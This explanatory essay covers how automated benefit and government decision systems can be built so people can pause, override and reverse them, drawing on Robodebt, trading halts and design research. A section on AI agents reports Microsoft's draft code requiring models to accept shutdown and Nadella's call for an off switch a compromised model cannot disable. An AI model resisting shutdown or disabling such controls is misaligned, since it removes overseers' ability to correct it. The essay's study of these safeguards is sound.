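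The duty comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary doubted that it could select the pupils in time, partly because teachers were refusing to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to abolish selection. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. He hadn't found out whether the council could manage without the teachers, so he lacked the information he needed to call its decision unreasonable.

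Huq would extend this duty to the software. An official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation to end someone's rent support should not only check the tenant's income but also know how reliable the system is and whether it suits that kind of case. The more she relies on the system, the more her agency should find out about it.

The courts intervene, though, only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. It isn't enough that further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests stricter review when AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is flexible enough, because a system's reliability can become central to whether a decision is rational. He may be right about the principle, but a tenant would have to find out that the agency used AI, find a lawyer and persuade a judge that the agency had gathered too little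 information. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and warned that some people would be unable to get redress.

### Australia's unfinished reform

In 2023, the Royal Commission on Robodebt called on the Australian government to consider legislation to create a consistent framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, speaking to 46 interested parties and receiving more than 40 submissions (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2024). In July 2026, the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework. Two months later, a spokesperson said that consultations were continuing, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined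 health care* (2026).

For now, agencies work under general administrative law and some limited policies. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) notes that the Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions is voluntary and that the government's mandatory policy covers only AI. Robodebt would have fallen outside that policy, and would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act too. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four said they did so. From 10 December 2026, companies will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions their programs make (techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). A person whose application a program refused won't learn that from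 such a general description.

Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would stop federal agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating, explain results to the people affected and let staff override high-risk systems. The bill would also set up a public register of systems, which the Ombudsman could audit.

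Unlike Chaney's general rule, the government's bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Under Chaney's rule, a program could check whether a disabled woman had missed a deadline, but an official would have to judge whether her carer's death excused it. The government's bill would let the program do both. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that this would also make automated decisions harder to review. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published a similar criticism, while accepting that people aren't always better than machines at making decisions.

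OPC, the government's drafting office, warns departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026) that Senate committees will check whether a system might restrict an official's discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". Such inflexibility has long been a ground for challenging decisions by human officials who follow a policy without considering the person affected.

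Chaney's rule on discretion protects only the discretion that other laws leave in place. The government can replace "may" with a formula, as it did for aged care funding, and then there is no discretionary judgement left to automate. The override requirement would then matter more, as would Chaney's proposal to let a tribunal make a high-risk decision afresh. Her policy paper describes disability funding appeals in which the tribunal can only tell the department to reassess the person and put the new answers into the same tool.

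The government is unlikely to support the bill. Chaney introduced it and gave her second-reading speech on the same day, and OPAX records no later stage.

### Does the payment continue during a challenge?

| Law or proposal | Who must act, and when | Is the decision on hold during a challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation needs a valid exception before it automates, and must answer a request within a month, or three if the request is complex | No, unless another law says so |
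| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider builds in oversight before sale, and the deployer assigns trained staff, from December 2027 | No, but the deployer must suspend a system it has reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights |
| UK, Article 22C | The organisation informs the person and provides human intervention if she asks, since February 2026 | No |
| Chaney's bill | The agency assesses risks before automating, then explains decisions and provides an override for high-risk uses | Her policy paper proposes a rapid review, not a pause |

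Suppose an agency in the EU wrongly stops a tenant's rent support of €600 a month on 1 March. She asks for a human review that day, and the agency takes the full three months allowed to answer. It has met its deadline, but she has gone without €1,800 in support for March, April and May. She could lose her home before anyone has to tell her that the software was wrong. The AI Act's stop button doesn't help her either, because the agency's staff control it and stopping the system doesn't automatically restore her payments.

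Other rules do put decisions on hold. Under US Medicaid rules, a patient who asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect generally keeps her care until the hearing officer decides. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a similar pause on pursuing disputed debts. Both measures add slack where a mistake would do the most harm, though people who owe money or don't qualify can also gain time by objecting. US states may try to reclaim the cost of care from patients who lose, which could discourage some people with good cases from asking for a hearing.

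### A right to freedom from automation

Ziyaad Bhorat proposes a much broader right than these laws guarantee. He wants to protect our ability to work, to know the source of the content we consume, and to make our own decisions. He would combine existing protections under a single right to freedom from automated systems, with human alternatives and ways to opt out, especially from automated decisions. He doesn't propose dismantling the technology, and he thinks people can establish such a right socially before any state enforces it.

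In 2016, the South African supermarket chain Pick n Pay tested self-checkouts, faced boycotts from the country's largest union federation, and soon dropped the trial. People there kept a human alternative without relying on a legal right, because they could put collective pressure on the company. Benefit claimants rarely have that kind of power and can't switch to another housing agency, so they have more need of a right that a court will enforce.

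An opt-out would help someone who can't use a website or whose circumstances don't fit the form. But people can refuse an automated decision only if they know about it, and many Robodebt recipients didn't know how the department had calculated their debts. Going to a human could also be slower, as it was for New Zealanders whose reviews went into the staff backlog. It also achieves little if the official can't change the result.

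Bhorat's three abilities also need very different remedies. Retraining protects someone's ability to work, and readers can learn from a label that software wrote an article, but neither remedy restores a tenant's rent money. As a political aim, the combined right may persuade people that these problems have a common cause, but a law would have to specify which official must act, by what date, and whether the tenant keeps receiving money until then.

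## How can automated systems be built so that people can still stop and correct them?

A court can order an agency to keep paying a tenant during her appeal, but the agency will struggle to obey if its software has no way to continue a disputed claim. Designers decide early on whether software will allow such interventions. They can give people time to act, a way to stop the system and a way to undo what it did, though this usually makes the system slower or more expensive.

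### High automation with high human control

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) argues that automation and human control are separate, and that a good design can have a lot of both. He illustrates this by comparing four ways of giving a hospital patient pain relief. Many designers assume that more automation must mean less human control, and Shneiderman blames this partly on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. The scale runs from a person deciding everything to a computer acting alone and ignoring people, so every step towards automation takes some control away.

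| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, within fixed limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, software adjusts the dose to her condition, and hospital staff monitor the pumps |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | A machine chooses the dose from sensors, which can't measure how much pain she feels |

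Shneiderman prefers the design with the trigger and the software. He makes an exception for actions that leave no time for a person to intervene, such as inflating an airbag. Those need careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring instead.

The pain pump is a convincing example, but the patient who controls it is also the person it treats. In a benefits office, software could give an official excellent control and the claimant none. Shneiderman also relies more on examples than on measurements, and leaves developing objective measures of control to future research. He acknowledges that people may still lose their skills or stop paying attention.

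### Decoupling

When an agency connects its records directly to its payments, a clerical error can stop someone's money overnight. Decoupling removes or weakens that connection. For example, a change of address could open a query for an official without being able to alter the payment.

Dulac and colleagues argue that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals as tightly coupled ones. Air traffic control is good evidence that this can work on a large scale, because it keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. They also describe the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that was lost although none of its parts had failed. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a false landing signal, and the software shut down the engines too early. If the software had ignored signals from the legs until the craft was near the ground, the false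 one would have done no harm. Similarly, a benefits program could ignore a bank deposit until somebody has established whose money it is.

Decoupling an agency's records from its payments costs money because the agency pays some people for longer than it should, and staff have to handle queries that software used to settle. It can also leave people unaware of one another's work. In Dulac and colleagues' account of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, different people made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how their decisions would combine. The agency therefore still needs somebody who understands how its records and payments affect each other.

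### Delay before harmful actions

Holding an automated action for a set time gives people a chance to find an error before it does damage. What happens when the hold ends matters more than how long it lasts. Sheridan and Verplank's scale distinguishes a computer that acts unless somebody vetoes the action in time from one that acts only if somebody approves. New Zealand's benefit reviews acted unless somebody intervened, which is why a backlog of forms cost people money.

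Hospital pain pumps use a different kind of delay. After each dose, the pump typically blocks another for six to ten minutes, according to Shneiderman, and it also limits the total dose over one to four hours. The limit works even if the patient is drowsy and no nurse is watching.

A benefits agency that delays an action also has to make sure a notice reaches the person affected, or have an official investigate even if that person doesn't reply. A long delay alone didn't help Patti Jo Cahoo in Michigan. During a delay, people who don't qualify keep receiving money. Agencies can limit that cost by delaying only harmful actions, such as benefit cuts, and letting increases take effect at once.

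### Automatic halts

Some failures spread too fast for people to stop, and sometimes people hesitate, as Knight Capital's staff did. An automatic halt stops the process when a measurement crosses a threshold, and people work out the cause afterwards.

US stock exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, in force since 2013, these halts depend on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close.

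| Fall in the index | What the exchanges do |
|---|---|
| 7% | Stop trading for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Stop trading for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Stop trading for the rest of the day |

During the Flash Crash in 2010, the existing market-wide trading halt wasn't triggered because the Dow fell by slightly less than the 10% then required. Regulators responded by adding halts for individual shares. For large companies, exchanges now normally block trades more than 5% above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at one of those limits for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The limits are wider for smaller companies.

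The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. The exchanges were judging their own rules, though, and nobody can know what would have happened on those days without a halt. On three of the four days, the index closed more than 7% down. A halt is meant to give investors time to think and can't remove a good reason to sell, so those losses don't mean the halts failed.

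Halts can also make a fall worse. If investors expect trading to stop, they may rush to sell first, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model how it can arise. It may have occurred in China in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the rule may have been only partly responsible.

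Halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders found it hard to price a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading.

A benefits agency can halt its software automatically without worrying that claimants will rush to act first. If the software normally stops 200 payments a day, the agency could prevent it from stopping more than 400 until an official has looked at a sample. This would catch a new rule that suddenly stops 2,000. It would miss a steady error, because if the limit were based on past averages, Robodebt's 500 debts a day would count as normal once the scheme had been running for a while.

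### Reversible actions and staged release

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Many of them couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike later said it would release such updates in stages, starting with a small group.

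Staged release limits how many people a mistake reaches, and it is better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose an agency plans to apply a new rule to 100,000 claimants and first tries it on 1,000 chosen at random. If the rule wrongly stops one payment in 200, the trial will harm about five people, while a full release would harm about 500. The trial is more than 99% likely to include at least one person affected by this fault, but less than 10% likely to include anyone affected by a fault that occurs in one claim in 10,000.

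Somebody also has to check the results, because the five people may not know that the agency made a mistake. During the trial, claimants in the same situation get different treatment, and those outside the trial have to wait for any improvement.

To reverse a decision, the agency needs a record of what the software changed and the earlier value. Shneiderman includes reversible actions among his design principles, and notes that with good logs, market managers can often repair the damage from a flash crash. But if a tenant loses her flat because the agency wrongly withheld six weeks of rent support, paying her the money later doesn't give her back the flat once the landlord has let it to somebody else.

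### A fallback that people have practised

People can't safely switch off an automated system unless someone can take over its work. Shneiderman gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic control system, MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down because of a reading from a single sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the user manual, and pilots weren't trained to switch to manual control. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots had working controls, but they weren't an adequate fallback because they didn't know what was pushing the nose down.

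A benefits agency could have a small team decide 2% of cases by hand every month without seeing the software's answer. This would keep the team in practice, and the agency could find errors by comparing the team's decisions with the software's. The team couldn't handle every case during a long breakdown, but the agency could pay everyone last month's amount and correct the differences later, as long as somebody had prepared and tested that procedure.

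Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, point out that pilots, doctors and financial controllers already have to refresh their skills regularly. They suggest that people who work with AI should likewise sometimes do their tasks without it. They know of no studies testing whether such training helps people cope with AI failures, so the case for it rests mostly on older forms of automation. The cost is clearer than the benefit, because employers have to pay people for work that software could do.

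### Overrides and appeals

An official with an override can deal with a case that the designers didn't foresee. On the aircraft carriers that safety researchers studied, even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing, but Dulac and colleagues note that junior crew could not order one. The same principle supports letting a caseworker keep a payment going on her own authority, but requiring a second official's agreement to stop one.

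Caseworkers should record why they override the software, because their reasons can reveal a fault in it. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, a US system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. It counts all the medicines a person has bought, including painkillers for a pet. If doctors could override the score and write "for the dog", the system's managers would soon know what to fix. In practice, doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers and could lose their licences, so they have a strong reason to follow its advice. Whoever reads the recorded reasons should therefore look for faults in the software, and managers shouldn't judge staff by how often they override it. Some overrides will still be mistakes, as the research on human review found.

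An appeal protects a person only if it comes before the harm. If Grant Bauserman's protest in Michigan had automatically blocked collection, he would have kept his tax refund. The block has to be automatic because officials who had to approve each block could fall behind. Some people will appeal only to gain time, which gives the agency a good reason to decide appeals quickly.

### Who understands the system?

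An agency could adopt all these measures and still have nobody who understands how the software behaves. The idea of "meaningful human control" addresses this problem. The term was introduced in 2013 by the campaign group Article 36, in a report on British weapons, and spread to other uses of AI. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that it still has no universally accepted definition.

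The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions:

1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it is capable of and what effects it may have, and can also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

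One example used to illustrate tracking is a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Robodebt's averaging had a similar fault, because it relied on people's total earnings instead of what they earned each fortnight.

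The tracing condition is not met when one person understands how a system can go wrong and another understands that she is responsible for the decisions made with it. Suppose a programmer knows that benefits software often confuses people with similar names, but assumes that officials check every match. The official knows she is responsible for the decision, but believes the matches are reliable. Neither has both kinds of understanding, even though both are competent and the official is in the loop.

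People can also be responsible for a failure because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. By the same reasoning, a manager who gives an official 500 decisions a day to check is responsible when the official fails to check them. This is a good reason not to habitually blame whoever was nearest when the system failed.

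Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a system is fair. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is clearly to blame. A minister who knowingly uses bad arithmetic to save money might meet the conditions too, so claimants still need a way to contest the minister's choice.

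The account is also hard to apply, because people disagree about which reasons are relevant. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers can use it more easily. Liu and Xu suggest a more practical approach, in which AI decides low-risk matters alone, decides medium-risk ones under supervision, and only assists people with high-risk ones. They count data entry as low-risk, but a wrong entry can stop someone's rent support if a payment program relies on it. The agency therefore has to judge a task's risk by everything that depends on it.

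### Keeping officials' judgement independent

Buijsman and colleagues propose ways to help professionals who take advice from AI make competent judgements and act on values that are really their own. These proposals would help an official use an override well.

They first propose that the software warn an official when a particular result may be wrong. It could do so when a case is unlike those it learned from, or when it has found evidence for a different conclusion, such as a vet's prescription. They think such warnings are more promising than current methods of explaining AI, which have brought users little or no benefit in tests, but they admit there is no direct evidence that the warnings work. Too many warnings could be useless, like the 97 emails that went unread at Knight.

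Zerilli and colleagues would give people and AI separate tasks instead of making people correct a machine. In one study, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system each examined every scan, and either could flag it. This found more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved staff time. The radiologist did not see the AI's opinion before forming her own, so she could not defer to it.

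Finally, they recommend some "positive friction", which means making a system slightly less smooth so that people stop and think. They call for more research on whether this works. In an experiment they describe, people wrote about social media with help from a biased AI assistant, and their own opinions moved towards its bias. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed noticed the bias. A benefits official might similarly come to suspect the claimants that her software flags. She could take an extra minute or two to write down her own view before seeing the software's recommendation, so that she has something to compare it with.

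### Stopping an AI agent mid-task

AI agents carry out a series of actions on their own, such as searching files, sending messages and changing records. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The code bans certain actions, and Microsoft asked for comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

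THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than break the rules to complete it. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so it shows what the company wants but not how its models behave. The company intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

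Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed protections that don't depend on the model's good behaviour. In October he set out seven rules for companies that use AI, including "Trust the model the least" (Constantin, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, 2026). He thinks companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. He also called for tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures (Free Press Journal, *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*). He said companies shouldn't simply accept a model maker's assurances (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI*, 2026).

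The two proposals work best together. Training may get a model to stop when told, but if the training fails, the company needs an off switch that the model can't disable. Microsoft would profit if companies bought more security software, but that doesn't make the advice wrong.

How much damage a stop button prevents depends on how quickly somebody uses it. Suppose a housing agency asks an agent to merge duplicate records, and it changes ten a second. If an official needs five minutes to notice a fault and stop it, the agent will have changed 3,000 records. The agency can keep the changes reversible by having the agent work on a copy, which staff compare with the original before replacing it. It can also make the agent halt automatically after every 100 changes until a person checks a sample, and decouple it from payments by withholding the passwords it would need to alter them.

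Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do harm. If the agent has deleted a tenant's old record but not yet created the new one, the tenant may be left out of the next payment run. Its software should therefore complete both steps or neither, as banks do when they move money between accounts. The agency also needs somebody who can finish the work without the agent.

### A benefit suspension, redesigned

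Suppose a woman receives £150 a week towards her rent. An employer mistypes another worker's insurance number, so the payroll data list her as having a full-time job. The original system automatically stops her payment because of the mismatch. The redesigned system adds a notice, a hold of up to four weeks and a named official.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Monday, the mismatch appears** | Software suspends the payment | Software opens a query and can't change the payment |
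| **Tuesday** | The agency posts a general letter | The agency sends a letter and a text message with the employer's name, the recorded wage and the official's direct number |
| **Friday, payday** | She receives nothing | She receives £150 |
| **She telephones** | The call centre can't restore the payment | The official asks the employer to check the number, and closes the query |
| **If she doesn't reply** | The payment stays off | The official tries other ways to reach her and asks the employer for evidence |
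| **After four weeks** | She is still waiting for a review, which takes six weeks | If the official hasn't decided, the payment continues and her manager takes over the case |
| **If the official stops the payment and she appeals** | She waits without money | The payment continues until a tribunal decides |

The official can keep the payment going without anyone's permission. To stop it, she needs a written reason, a colleague's agreement and evidence other than the mismatch.

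These protections cost money. Suppose the agency finds 1,000 mismatches a month, of which 800 are correct and 200 are mistakes. During a full four-week hold, it pays £480,000 to people who don't qualify, and later recovers half. Staff also spend an hour on each case, at £30 an hour. The net cost is £270,000, or £1,350 for each of the 200 households that would otherwise have gone six weeks without rent support.

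In general, the cost per household protected is [(1 − *p*)*BH*(1 − *r*) + *c*]/*p*, where *p* is the proportion of mismatches that are mistakes, *B* is the weekly benefit, *H* is the average hold in weeks, *r* is the proportion of overpayments recovered and *c* is the staff cost per case. If officials settle the average query in one week, the cost falls to £450. If 40% of the mismatches are mistakes and the hold lasts four weeks, the cost is £525. Holds therefore give the best value when the data are poor and officials work quickly. These figures leave out the cost of appeals.

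Engineers and scientists can inform the question of whether £1,350 is too much to spend on keeping a family's rent paid, but they can't settle it. Dulac and colleagues call such questions "trans-scientific", a term they borrow from the physicist Alvin Weinberg.

### Complexity, delay and budget cuts

Safeguards can cause failures, as Perrow warned about redundancy, and several can fail together from a shared cause. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had fitted the new oil plugs without seals. In the redesigned benefits system, the letter, the text message and the official's telephone call could all fail if the woman's contact details are out of date. Her payment would still continue unless somebody found evidence against her, and that protection doesn't depend on reaching her. Agencies should prefer safeguards like this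 one, which limit what the software can do, to safeguards that add another program.

Backups can also make people careless. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because managers believed a second seal would hold if the first failed. An official may likewise approve a doubtful suspension because she expects the tribunal to correct it.

The second objection is that safeguards slow down help for people who need it. South Africa's grant reached millions of people quickly in 2020 because officials didn't examine every application. Delaying only harmful actions mostly answers this objection, since software could still approve a clear claim in seconds. But some actions help one person and harm another. An investigation that intrudes on a family may protect a child, and delaying it would leave the child at risk. If a thief has changed the bank details on a claim, immediately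 stopping the payment protects the claimant. Designers have to decide such cases separately, and will sometimes have good reason to let the system act first.

Budget cuts may be the most serious threat, because a safeguard seems unnecessary when it works. Dulac and colleagues quote an analysis of the space shuttle programme in which fears about funding "gradually eroded a number of vital procedures". In the redesigned system, checking 1,000 mismatches a month takes about seven full-time officials. If the agency dismisses three of them, the queue grows and the agency pays more people who don't qualify. Those extra payments give managers a reason to hire staff, but the finance ministry could also use them to argue for abolishing the hold.

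A law can make the hold harder to remove, though a government with a majority can repeal it. US trading halts are relatively secure because the rules requiring them apply to every exchange, so no exchange can gain business by dropping them. A benefits agency has no such arrangement, but it could publish how many wrongful suspensions its officials prevent each month. Anyone who proposes to save £270,000 by ending the hold would then also have to account for the 200 households.
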